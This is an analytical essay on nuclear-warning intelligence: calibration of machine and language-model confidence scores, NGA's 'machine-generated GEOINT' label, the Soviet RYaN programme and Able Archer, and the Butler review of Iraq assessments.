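A score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Nine in ten items scored 90% should turn out to be true. Checking this requires a large set of scored items whose truth is known by other means, and a count of how many in each score band were true.

The result holds only for conditions like those of the check. If the launcher software is tested on 1,000 tiles, half of which contain launchers, it produces 475 correct flags and, on average, half a false one, so 99.9% of its flags are real. In the field, with 50 launchers in a million tiles, only 5% of the same software's flags are real. If its developers tuned the scores on the test set and nobody corrected those scores for the rarity of launchers, a flag marked "99%" in the field would be wrong about 19 times in 20.

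Language models can state how confident they are in an answer, but their stated confidence may have little to do with how often they are right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and far too confident on hard ones. One task was to estimate a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and to state the probability that the estimate was within a year. The models put it at 34% on average, but the true chance was under 10%. Overconfidence on hard questions matters more here, because easy questions seldom reach a minister.

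Newer models do better, at least the good ones. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored them by the average of

(*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses blindly among four options and honestly reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The best two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105, which is a rather thin human baseline. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst, at 0.367, was one of Google's most recent, so a buyer can't assume that a newer model is better calibrated.

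Part of the problem is that a model's stated confidence is generated text, like the rest of its output. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. Developers can correct for this by adjusting the scores against data kept back from training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models (2026)* describes a method that reads an estimate of accuracy from inside the model and steers the stated confidence to match, which reduced the error in every model tested. Both methods help, but they still need known cases to check against, and nuclear warning mostly lacks these.

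Translating between words and numbers also adds some noise. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentage each of 11 expressions of probability stood for. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. But they put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people, and most gave "unlikely" a somewhat higher probability than people do. When the models also had to explain their answers, each model's answers became more consistent, but the models disagreed more with one another. If an agent writes that an attack is possible and a program records this as 51%, a vague remark becomes an estimate of roughly even odds.

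Published tests of whether language models can rate sources cover public material rather than spies. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave three 2024 models the homepages of 2,302 news sites and compared their ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff rate news outlets. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites. They agreed less often on the reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini rated a third of these unreliable. The models made this mistake more often with sites that leaned to the political right. They disagreed widely with one another on sites of middling credibility. *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation* reports almost no agreement between models and people on credibility.

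NewsGuard's ratings are opinions, and a homepage provides limited evidence. Even so, Loru and colleagues' models produced explanations with terms such as "sensationalism" and "neutral tone", which suggests that they partly judged style. A program that rates agents' reports this way might underrate an honest agent's badly written report and overrate a well-written forgery.

### What a high score can conceal

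The rating "confirmed by other sources" was always the weak spot of the Admiralty code. Samet asked what happens when a few sources confirm one another by repeating the same improbable claim. The captains in his study gave a report rated E1 a 75% chance of being true on average, so they considered even an unreliable source's report likely to be true if other sources confirmed it. If one man tells his story to two intelligence services, one of them passes it to an ally, and a newspaper prints a version, a program that collects all four reports may count them as separate confirmations even though they all come from him.

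In the launcher example, an independent second sensor raised the share of flags that were real from 5% to 98%. If the second report is a copy of the first, it confirms every flag, false ones included, and the share stays at 5%. Software that treats the two as independent will still calculate 98%. Analysts make the same mistake, but they can sometimes recognise a familiar phrase and ask where it came from. That clue may be lost once a language model has summarised each report in different words. The best defence is to record where each report originated and to count two reports as one until someone has shown that they are independent.

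Errors caused by unfamiliar conditions are harder to notice. Suppose the first heavy snow of winter raises the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.5% because snow-covered lorries resemble covered launchers. The software now produces about 5,000 false flags instead of 1,000, and fewer than one flag in a hundred is real. The flags' scores stay above the threshold even though they are now less reliable, because the model learned to compare shapes and was never trained to detect a change of season. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites evidence of a similar weakness in language models, whose estimates of their own accuracy get worse when conditions change.

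For nuclear reconnaissance, a crisis is a more worrying change than snow, which people can easily see. Forces on alert disperse, hide and change their routines, and a model trained on years of peacetime images has had few examples of this to learn from. It could therefore be least accurate when leaders most want its help. A separate program can compare incoming images with the training data and warn when they differ, but someone must then decide whether to keep using the model's scores.

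Deception differs from both of these because an opponent will look for the weakness. If the opponent places 50 decoys among the 50 launchers in the example, and the decoys fool both the camera and the radar at the same rates as real launchers, about 45 launchers remain after both checks, along with 45 decoys and one ordinary mistake. Real launchers now make up about half of what remains, down from 98%, and the decoys score just as high. A second sensor is good at removing accidental errors, but it removes only the decoys that the opponent didn't design to fool it.

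An opponent can also corrupt the model's training data before a crisis. If it parks decoys in the open for years, analysts may label them as launchers, and the model will learn to do the same. Whitworth warned the Defense Writers Group of "very clever adversaries" who would confound both training data and models. He trusted analysts with ten to forty years' experience to notice quickly and recalibrate. They may well notice some of the deception, but people can be fooled too. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an informant known as Curveball supplied fabricated claims that became a significant part of the case for war.

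Analysts can help identify decoys by checking for signs of real use that the other side would have found hard to fake. An inflatable truck, for example, needs no fuel deliveries and has no crew to phone home. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always wanted several overlapping sources behind an identification. To detect deception, those sources also need to be of different kinds.

### What automation does better

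Governments should still use software to search images despite these problems. NGA holds more than 290 petabytes of data in one company's cloud, and without software most new images would go unseen, along with any launchers in them. A program that finds 47 of 50 launchers is far better than that, even if it wastes some of an analyst's week.

The gains in speed are large too, if NGA's own figures are right. Whitworth said that new tools had cut the time needed to make a map from about two months to 20 minutes. He also said that a team of 20 at Fort Bragg had matched the targeting work of a wartime cell in Iraq with more than 2,000 people. He had earlier told reporters that one product, which once took about 600 hours of staff time, now took 200. A faster first pass can also leave more time for judgement later, unless more flags take up that time.

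These figures mostly measure speed, however. Whitworth even said the best way to judge a year was by how quickly the models ran. For nuclear warning, the share of flags that prove correct matters more, and an agency can double its speed without improving that share.

Consistency may be the better argument for using machines. A detector with fixed settings gives the same tile the same score every time, whereas Samet's captains couldn't agree on what "fairly reliable" meant. Its error rates can also be measured by running it overnight on 10,000 old pictures whose contents are known, a test that would be impractical with a group of captains. The drawback is that a consistent program repeats its mistakes. Ten analysts will probably make different errors, but one model may misidentify the same kind of lorry in every garrison in the country. Several garrisons could then appear to empty at once,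 which looks much like preparation for war.

### The "machine-generated GEOINT" label

NGA uses machines to help its analysts, but it now also sends out some products that no analyst has worked on. In June 2025 Whitworth announced that these products carry a standard marking with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence agencies to use such a marking routinely, and that the products reach the highest levels of government. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’: NGA circulates AI-generated intel, director says* gives the fullest account.

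The marking contains a matrix showing which part of the work a machine did, exploitation (interpreting the image) or dissemination (sending the product out). The difference matters because a picture that an analyst interpreted and a program forwarded deserves more trust than one that nobody looked at. Software also writes the marking, using information included with the product. NGA would not release an image of the template or its full wording.

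Whitworth said that commanders, the defence secretary and the President should know what they are looking at, so that they can assess it, ask further questions and understand the risk. He also said that people should have the humility to accept that there is now too much data for them to handle, and that a model may need to be "humble enough" for a human to double-check it in matters such as targeting and warning.

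The label is a good idea because it addresses Shanahan's worry that leaders may not know when software has shaped their information. With the label, an official knows that a machine interpreted the image and can refuse to act until an analyst has looked at it.

But the matrix, as Whitworth describes it, shows only who or what did the work. It omits the threshold, how often similar flags have proved correct, whether the conditions resembled the training data, and how many separate sources support the find. For the launchers, the label "machine-generated" would apply equally to a flag with a 5% chance of being real and one with a 98% chance. A more useful line, with invented figures, would read: "About 1 in 20 flags like this has been a launcher; one sensor; snow cover outside tested conditions; no analyst has looked."

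Whitworth's phrase for such products, "no human hands", could also mislead a reader about who is responsible. Analysts labelled the examples, an engineer or manager set the threshold, and somebody decided that the product could go out unreviewed. If the flag is wrong, an inquiry would need to examine those people's choices. A label could give the date of the model's last test and name the office that approved it, so that the official would know whom to contact.

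Software fills in the label from the product's own records, so any error in those records is copied into the label. If an analyst clicks "approve" without opening the image, the records may show human review, and the reader will trust the result more than she should. Labels also can't help with the launchers that fell below the threshold, because the software produces nothing to label. A minister can learn about those only by asking how many the system usually misses.

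The marking may also be lost before the information reaches a minister. An analyst who uses the flag in a written assessment may reduce it to a clause such as "imagery indicates that launchers have left the garrison". Unless she includes the marking too, the minister will read this as something a person saw.

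## Operation RYaN: a computer-scored search for signs of nuclear attack

In the early 1980s the Soviet leadership received many reports that had lost their origins in this way from Operation RYaN, a search for signs that the West was about to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, began the operation in May 1981 together with the GRU, its military counterpart. RYaN is a difficult case for the view that senior judgement can correct a bad warning system, because the mistake came from the most senior people.

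### The model and the catalogue

Accounts of RYaN often fail to distinguish the computer model, which compared Soviet and American strength, from the list of warning signs that officers abroad had to look for.

*The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990) gives the fullest description of the model. It is a secret review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, and became public in 2015. The KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s, and told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that the KGB could not assess the strategic balance without such a model. The database held 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly drawn from the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new data. The state planning committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force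 and currency reserves. The Politburo reportedly received the results monthly.

The program set American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power on the same scale. Its experts thought a score of 60, and preferably 70, would keep the Soviet Union safe from a first strike. By 1984 the score was 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would reportedly warn the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

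This score measured relative strength, which is different from an intention to attack. KGB analysts bridged the gap with an assumption: if the United States ever gained decisive superiority, it might be tempted to strike first. Ordinary economic growth could therefore push the score towards an alarm. Suppose that Soviet strength had stood still after 1984 while American strength grew by 3% a year. Four years later the score would have been

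45 / 1.03<sup>4</sup> ≈ 40,

even if nobody in Washington had given war a thought. Better data would not have corrected this, since the error was in the assumption.

The board could not establish how much the model influenced the Politburo. It suspected that a number from a computer particularly appealed to these leaders, almost all of whom had trained as engineers.

The list of warning signs survives in East German copies. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents a KGB catalogue from November 1984 with 292 indicators under the headings of politics, the military, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy. East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, later reported that it could cover 226 of them to some degree. In 1984 the KGB set aside 300 posts for a new RYaN division and filled 50. The 200 people who fed data into the model may have been a different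 group.

It isn't clear how much of what the officers found reached the computer. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) counts agents' reports among the 40,000 elements. But the former CIA officer Benjamin Fischer, in his part of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, finds no sign that the two services ranked the 292 indicators or gave them numerical weights. Markus Wolf, who ran East German foreign intelligence, noted in 1984 that Soviet computer plans tended not to materialise. "Computer-scored" therefore describes the monthly balance of power better than it describes the search for individual signs.

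### Blood banks, cattle and paintings

Some indicators were sensible, such as the movements of the aircraft from which an American president would command a nuclear war, but others happen all the time. The innocent explanations in this table are illustrations, except for the blood drive, which did produce a report.

| What officers had to look for | What else could cause it |
|---|---|
| Blood drives and fuller blood banks | A local appeal for donors |
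| Mass slaughter of cattle | Drought, disease or a fall in the price of beef |
| Unusual movements of gold, jewellery and rare paintings in New York | A big auction, or nervous investors |
| Prominent people or their families suddenly leaving home | A school holiday or a sick parent |
| Changes in how the US National Archives treated its most important documents | Repairs to the building |
| Unusual activity at government offices, including the White House car park | A late-night row over the budget |
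| Large exercises and troop flights | The same exercises as last year |

Such signs can have some value. According to US Army training material that Schaefer and colleagues mention, a watcher could have used pizza deliveries to the Pentagon to guess that the 1991 attack on Iraq was coming. But the Pentagon presumably also orders pizza when no war is coming, and a watcher needs to know how often that happens.

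A long list of indicators makes this worse. Suppose each of the 226 indicators has a 1% chance of looking abnormal in any two weeks for an innocent reason, and they vary independently. By the same calculation as for the drone patrols, the chance that at least one looks abnormal in that time is about 90%, and officers would find about 59 suspicious signs a year in a country at peace. In reality the signs tend to appear together, because a large military exercise moves troops, changes radio traffic and keeps officials at their desks. Fischer finds only a passing reference in the files to the risk of a false conclusion, and nothing on how many signs together would have counted as a warning.

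### How the reports came back as evidence

At the conference that launched RYaN, KGB chairman Yuri Andropov told his officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack (Fischer, 1997, *A Cold War Conundrum*). Andropov had some reasons for concern. American ships and aircraft were probing close to Soviet borders. NATO also planned to base Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and Soviet planners believed these could reach Moscow in about eight minutes. The fear also predated the Reagan administration. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) describes a 1972 exercise at which Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million of their citizens. But Andropov presented a possibility as a fact, and the orders that followed were based on that claim.

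In February 1983 Moscow sent its offices in NATO countries a standing assignment to uncover preparations for a nuclear attack. They had to report every two weeks, even when they had found nothing new.

None of the political officers who worked on RYaN in the KGB's London office believed that an attack was close, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was wrong. But the office went on sending reports. In March 1984 it sent a top-priority cable, marked "of strategic importance", about a cruise missile exercise at Greenham Common, an air base in southern England. The information came from a British newspaper. That month a junior officer also sent an urgent message after hearing a BBC item on cruise missiles. Headquarters singled out the office for praise when it passed on news of a local campaign for blood donors.

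KGB reports from abroad customarily omitted specific sources, so a reader in Moscow could not tell that the "strategic" information had come from a newspaper. Fischer cites Yuri Shvets, a former KGB officer in Washington, who wrote that RYaN material went into the Politburo's daily briefing books. Leaders asked for signs of an attack, received some, grew more worried and asked for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, called this "a vicious circle of intelligence collection and assessment". Much of the London story probably also comes from him, so it depends heavily on one man's account.

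### Who could have stopped it

The head of the London office could have noted in each cable where the story came from and that his staff did not believe it. That would have been honest, but it would probably have hurt his career. Vladimir Kryuchkov, who ran KGB foreign intelligence, had specialists on American affairs with serious reservations about Andropov's view, but he became one of the programme's keenest supporters.

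Soviet ambassadors might have offered a more realistic picture of the governments they dealt with every week. But Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko signed a telegram ordering them not to obstruct KGB or GRU work, an order the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board describes as unprecedented. Gromyko had doubts himself, and in May 1983 he told the Politburo that he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies opposed a first strike. The search continued, even though he was one of the most senior men in the country and the Politburo could have ended it.

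Andropov was the main obstacle. He had ordered the search, and when he became General Secretary, the Soviet leader, in November 1982, he also became the most important reader of its results. He had chosen what to collect, had a settled view of what it meant, and would have had to decide what to do about it. Nobody above him could ask what evidence would change his mind. An American estimate of 1988, which the board quotes, traced the collection order to "high-level political concern". Adding more ministers to this chain would probably have achieved nothing, because they either shared his assumption or deferred to him.

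Some officials tried to improve the programme. In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, told Wolf that the indicators needed to be more precise to keep the services from deceiving themselves. Wolf added a note asking for constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis. Both were right, but neither challenged the belief that somebody was planning an attack. Wolf wrote in his memoirs that he had thought the programme a waste of time, but that such orders were not open to discussion.

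The programme even collected the evidence that should have ended it. Most fortnights contained no attack and no serious preparations for one. Suppose a leader starts out 20% sure that a plan to attack exists, and that honest reporting would have a 10% chance of exposing such a plan in any fortnight. After a year of 26 quiet reports, his belief should have fallen to

(0.2 × 0.9<sup>26</sup>) / (0.2 × 0.9<sup>26</sup> + 0.8) ≈ 1.6%.

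The figures are invented, but any reasonable ones would lower his belief. His belief can fall this way only if officers may report that they found nothing and headquarters counts those reports as evidence. Headquarters, however, praised its London officers for reporting on blood donors.

By early 1985, according to the board, KGB officers no longer took the threat seriously, and one who raised the subject with a friend at headquarters got a swear word in reply. But the monthly RYaN reports continued until at least April 1989, well into the years of disarmament.

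### Able Archer and the advice not to respond

Able Archer was an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. In 1983 it ran from 7 to 11 November, a few weeks after the false satellite alarm in September. NATO had added some new features. Staff tested a new procedure for sending the release orders, and the script moved forces on paper from normal readiness to general alert. Earlier scripts had kept them at general alert throughout. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. Jones and colleagues report that the larger manoeuvres around the exercise included flying 19,000 American soldiers to Europe in radio silence.

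A year later, the KGB catalogue listed large exercises, troop flights and changes in communications as signs of an attack, so a routine exercise could match several indicators at once.

The Soviet response went well beyond that of earlier years. From 4 to 10 November Soviet commanders suspended all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert, and Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions.

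Western intelligence detected some of this. Leonard Perroots, then intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe and later a lieutenant general, had to advise whether American forces should raise their readiness in response, and he recommended against it. The exercise ended, and by 11 November the Soviet alert was apparently over.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". It was lucky because, if Moscow did fear that the exercise was a cover for an attack, putting real American forces on alert during it would have looked like proof. It was ill-informed because Perroots did not know about that fear, and his superiors had given him no guidance on what a change in Soviet behaviour might mean. The board concluded that the officers involved had acted on instinct.

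The praise is therefore limited. Another officer with the same information could have matched the Soviet alert and defended the choice as ordinary prudence. Perroots was also a professional, not a politician, and no political leader checked his advice. The President's daily intelligence brief did not mention the exercise, and his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later could not recall hearing of it. As in Petrov's case, a competent officer had room to hold back, but doing so would have been much safer if someone had told him what the other side feared.

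The board was harsher about two later American estimates, from 1984, which dismissed Soviet leaders' warnings as propaganda and stated confidently that the leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. The board wanted analysts to state how likely each plausible explanation was and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose an analyst thinks the alarm is 85% likely to be propaganda and 15% likely to be real fear. Treating real fear as propaganda might do 100 units of harm, and treating propaganda as real fear only 5. Dismissing the alarm then has an expected harm of 0.15 × 100 = 15, while taking it seriously has an expected harm of 0.85 × 5, or about 4, so the less likely explanation should guide what the government does.

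Andropov could have defended RYaN with a similar calculation, since even a small chance of a surprise attack justifies looking for one. But that chance justifies little more than looking, because the calculation must also include the risk of firing first on a false alarm and causing the war that the search was supposed to prevent.

### The dispute over how close war was

Fischer has largely changed his position in this argument. In 1997 he concluded that the Soviet fear was genuine, though he thought no confrontation at the time was likely to grow into a full nuclear war. After reading the East German files, he wrote in *Forecasting Nuclear War* that the tone of the KGB cables had mesmerised him and others, and that the Soviets were nervous but not terrified.

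His evidence is good. In a private talk in 1981, Andropov told the East German security minister that the United States was "preparing for war, but it is not willing to start a war", and that it wanted enough superiority to declare checkmate without fighting. Gromyko's remarks to the Politburo support the same view. The bureaucracy also moved too slowly for people who expected missiles within days. An East German note dated 7 November 1983, the day Able Archer began, records Kryuchkov saying that work on detecting a surprise attack continued but no central decisions had been made. The Stasi did not begin collecting in earnest until 1985. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, dismissed RYaN as a sort of window dressing.

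The record of the exercise itself is thin. Gordievsky says that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its offices an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and implied that the countdown to a first strike might have begun. Nobody has published the telegram's text. American intelligence saw no large-scale Soviet mobilisation.

Jones and colleagues put more trust in the 1990 review because only the reviewers had access to all the American intelligence files on both sides' actions. The reviewers pointed out that Soviet commanders tried to hide many of their preparations, which would make little sense if the preparations were propaganda. They also admitted that it was hard to tell how deep the Soviet concern was. The fear was probably real, but the claim that war nearly began in November 1983 remains unproven. Much of the military evidence is still secret, so this assessment could change.

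If the doubters are right, Perroots's advice mattered less than his admirers think, because a higher American alert would have frightened fewer people in Moscow, but the case against the reporting system hardly changes. For eight years it sent leaders alarming reports that many of the people writing them did not believe. On this view the leaders only half believed the reports themselves, yet none of them stopped the system. The reports also stayed on file, where a new leader or a general in a real crisis could have read them without knowing how they came to be written.

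### How far the comparison with AI holds

RYaN's model was a weighted list, and people entered its data by hand. The published accounts do not explain how its designers set the weights, but they do not suggest that the program learned from data. The launcher software in the previous section does learn from data, and engineers can test it on old images. Nobody could have tested RYaN on past cases, because NATO had never launched a surprise attack.

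Software also lacks the London officers' motives. A detector with fixed settings will not label a lorry as a launcher because a minister is worried. But a worried minister can still cause more flags by ordering more pictures. Suppose the software wrongly flags one picture in 1,000 and examines 1,000 pictures of a region each day. It produces about one false flag a day. If the minister orders 5,000 pictures a day, it produces about five. A report that "detections have risen fivefold" would be accurate, but the rise would come from the extra searching and would not be evidence of greater danger. Reports should therefore give flags as a share of the pictures examined.

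Human inefficiency limited RYaN's loop. The London office often missed its fortnightly deadline, and Moscow had to send reminders. A system that points more sensors at whatever it has just flagged could repeat this loop many times a day.

The closest parallel with AI is the assumption behind the search. A language model told to find signs of attack preparations in a million documents will very likely return some, as the KGB's officers did. Whoever orders such a search should have to write down beforehand what result would count against the assumption, and a second search should look for that result. Someone who ordered neither search should then compare the two.

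## Senior judgement in the written assessment

Through Operation RYaN, Soviet leaders received many reports that the officers writing them did not believe. Britain and the United States try to prevent this by putting a committee between the raw reports and the leader. Analysts draft an assessment, specialists challenge it, and senior people settle the wording. In 2002 both countries assessed Iraq this way, and both were wrong on the main question of whether it had weapons of mass destruction.

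### How two governments agree on a text

In Britain, a policy department usually asks for the written assessment. The Joint Intelligence Organisation usually writes it, and the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) reviews and endorses it. The JIC brings together the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials from the departments that use their work. No minister sits on it. Under the JIC's published terms, members must alert their own ministers to any assessment that seems to call for action, and the chair has a particular duty to make sure the committee gives warning.

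The chair also runs the staff who write the drafts. Markson (2026), in *New chair of Joint Intelligence Committee named*, reported that Adrian Bird, then chief of defence intelligence, would take both posts on 3 July 2026 and answer to the cabinet secretary, the country's top civil servant. Combining the posts makes clear who is in charge, but it also gives the person who chairs the review a stake in the draft.

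The nearest American equivalent is the National Intelligence Estimate. A national intelligence officer, the senior analyst for a region or subject, draws up the questions and supervises the draft. Agency representatives go through it line by line. A board of agency heads, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, then approves it.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Joint Intelligence Organisation | A national intelligence officer, with analysts from the agencies |
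| Who challenges | Groups of specialists, then the JIC | Agency representatives, sometimes outside readers |
| Who signs | The JIC as a whole | The agency heads; the Director issues the estimate |
| How dissent appears | It doesn't, though the text may offer alternatives that every member thinks possible | In the text or a footnote, under the agency's name |

The British rule makes members argue until they agree, so a minister gets one clear answer. But she can't tell from the paper whether, for example, the defence specialists lost the argument.

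Recording dissent seems to help only if the people who decide get to read it. The American estimate on Iraq of October 2002 recorded dissent. The State Department's intelligence bureau found no compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, and the Energy Department doubted that some aluminium tubes were meant for enriching uranium. Both were right, but the estimate put the majority view first, and the shorter version that the CIA published left out the State Department's objection.

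### Iraq and the Butler review

In February 2004 the British government asked Lord Butler, a former cabinet secretary, to find out why its intelligence on Iraq had been wrong. His committee obtained the reports behind the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments, including reports that the agencies had rejected. It compared the reports with the assessments, and the assessments with what investigators had found in Iraq since the invasion.

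Stinson (2004) recounts in *Iraq Intelligence Failures* that after five months Butler's committee reported "serious flaws" in the intelligence. The government had made its case about Iraq's weapons in a public dossier of September 2002, based mainly on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC). Butler's committee printed the secret and public versions side by side, and much of the doubt in the secret version was missing from the public one.

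| What the JIC wrote in secret in 2002 | What the public heard on 24 September 2002 |
|---|---|
| There was "very little intelligence" on nuclear work, though the JIC judged that a programme existed | Prime Minister Tony Blair called the whole intelligence picture "extensive, detailed and authoritative" |
| There was no intelligence on specific plans for using chemical or biological weapons in a war | Blair said that Iraq had "existing and active military plans" for using them |
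| A foreign service's source had described mobile germ-weapon plants; nobody had corroborated this, but it was technically credible | The dossier said "we know from intelligence" that Iraq had continued to produce biological agents |

The first row is a little unfair to Blair, who was describing more than the nuclear evidence. The third row is the most damaging. Its source was Curveball, the fabricator discussed in the section on machine rating. According to the Acronym Institute's summary of the review, the claim about recent production of biological agents had to be dropped after the war because it was unreliable.

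Butler nevertheless found that the government had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits" but not beyond. He told reporters, according to RFE/RL, that his committee had found no deliberate distortion and no sign that senior JIC members' policy concerns had influenced assessments. If he was right, bad faith doesn't explain the failure, and Iraq is a fair test of what senior reviewers contribute when they try to do the job properly.

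### What the senior reviewers added

Seniority should help most in judging intentions. Butler's committee distinguished secrets from mysteries. The number of missiles in a garrison is a secret, which a spy or a satellite might uncover. How a leader would react to an ultimatum is a mystery, which people can only judge, because he may not know himself. Someone who has spent months negotiating with him may judge it better than an analyst who has only read his messages.

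On Iraq, that kind of knowledge misled senior officials. They knew that Saddam Hussein had hidden weapons from inspectors in the 1990s, and that Western agencies had underestimated his nuclear programme before the 1991 war. They took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons again. American investigators later concluded that he had partly wanted to keep Iran unsure whether he had them. Butler's committee warned that remembering one underestimate can lead people to overestimate the next time.

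The same JIC did much better on Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. In April 2000 it reported, from incomplete evidence, that uranium enrichment equipment was going to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. Specialists worked out the structure of the network over several years, while officials delayed breaking it up so they could learn who else was buying. By 2003 they judged that waiting had become too dangerous. That October, British and American intelligence had a ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy, and in December Libya gave up its programme. Deciding when to stop watching and act was a senior judgement, and it seems to have been a good one. The officials also had several kinds of evidence that supported one another, which they lacked on Iraq.

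Senior reviewers can also ask the question that everyone else has missed. Butler's committee gave an example from the Second World War, when Britain's leading rocket expert said that an object on a German test stand could not be a rocket. He knew only about solid-fuel rockets, which could not be built that large, but the Germans were using liquid fuel. Anyone in the room could have asked him which kinds of rocket he knew about, even without any knowledge of engineering.

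Senior people did not ask enough of these questions about Iraq. The dossier stated that Iraqi forces could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The underlying report apparently concerned short-range battlefield weapons, and Blair later told Parliament that he had not known this when MPs voted for war. Butler thought the JIC should not have used the claim without stating what it referred to. He was also surprised that nobody re-examined the intelligence in early 2003, when United Nations inspectors kept failing to find weapons.

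Seniority made things worse in one respect. Brian Jones, who led the chemical and biological weapons analysts in defence intelligence, objected in writing that the dossier's language was too strong. His superiors had judged another report themselves, and told him that it settled the matter but was too secret for his team to see. The Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) withdrew that report in 2003, and Butler concluded that Jones's specialists should have seen it. A senior reviewer who overrules specialists should at least let them examine the evidence he is relying on.

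In the case of the dossier, agreement by committee spread responsibility so widely that nobody suffered much for any errors. This weakens the remaining argument for senior review, which is that somebody is accountable for the result. Blair told Parliament that he took "full responsibility" for any errors. *What the Butler Committee Saw* reports that when a journalist asked Butler who was to blame, he answered that no single individual was and that "this was a collective operation". John Scarlett, the JIC's chairman at the time of the dossier, went on to run MI6, with Butler's support.

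Ownership left a written record, which may be its most practical benefit. Butler's committee could trace a claim from an agent's report to the dossier because officials had kept drafts and minutes. The government accepted the conclusions in full on the day they appeared, according to the UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*. In 2005 the government created a professional head of intelligence assessment, whose team now sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts. Butler also wanted future JIC chairs to be "demonstrably beyond influence", which in practice favours someone who can expect no further promotion.

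### Who may change the text

Politicisation can be as crude as an order to change a sentence. Probably more often, analysts learn which conclusions their readers welcome and begin to supply them. Analysts' own views on policy can also politicise their work by affecting what they choose to write about or how they phrase it.

The usual remedy is to divide the work. Leaders set the questions, say which risks they will accept, and decide what to do. Assessors say what the evidence shows, and leaders don't edit it. Comparing expected harms, as in the section on RYaN, shows why the division makes sense. Let *p* be the assessors' probability that a threat is real, *M* the harm from ignoring a real threat, and *N* the harm from acting against one that doesn't exist. Leaving everything else aside, acting does less expected harm when

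*p* > *N* / (*M* + *N*).

The assessors supply *p*, while *M* and *N* depend on what the leader values and will answer for. Suppose the assessors put the chance that a neighbour is building a bomb at 30%. A leader who thinks missing a bomb would be nine times as bad as an unnecessary strike should strike if the chance is above 10%. One who thinks the two errors equally bad should strike only if it is above 50%. At 30%, the first should strike and the second should wait, even though both accept the assessors' estimate.

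The temptation to edit the estimate comes later, when the leader has to defend her decision in public. "We struck on a 30% chance" is hard to say on television, and 80% would sound much better. But if she gets the number changed, neither she nor her successor can rely on the next estimate.

Leaders can also influence an answer by what they ask, as Andropov did when he ordered the search for signs of attack. The question should therefore appear at the top of the assessment, with the name of whoever asked it.

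### Iran in 2025

In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that the agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said that Iran's Supreme Leader had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, but that the country's stock of enriched uranium had never been larger. In June, after Israel had begun bombing Iran, reporters asked President Trump about her testimony. He said he didn't care what she had said and that he thought Iran was very close to having a weapon. A few days later he said she was wrong. Gabbard then accused the media of taking her out of context and wrote that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks to months if it decided to. American aircraft struck three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June.

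Trump and the agencies were partly answering different questions. The agencies had judged what Iran had decided. Trump was talking about how soon it could have a bomb, and a country can be weeks away from a bomb without building one.

Trump had a reasonable case. His envoys had been negotiating with Tehran since April, so he may have known things about Iranian intentions that analysts did not. Iran was also enriching uranium well beyond what a power station needs. The agencies could answer that they had held their view for years and that nobody had published evidence of a new Iranian decision. But Trump didn't need them to be wrong. A president who thinks an Iranian bomb intolerable can say openly that the probability of one is low and still order a strike.

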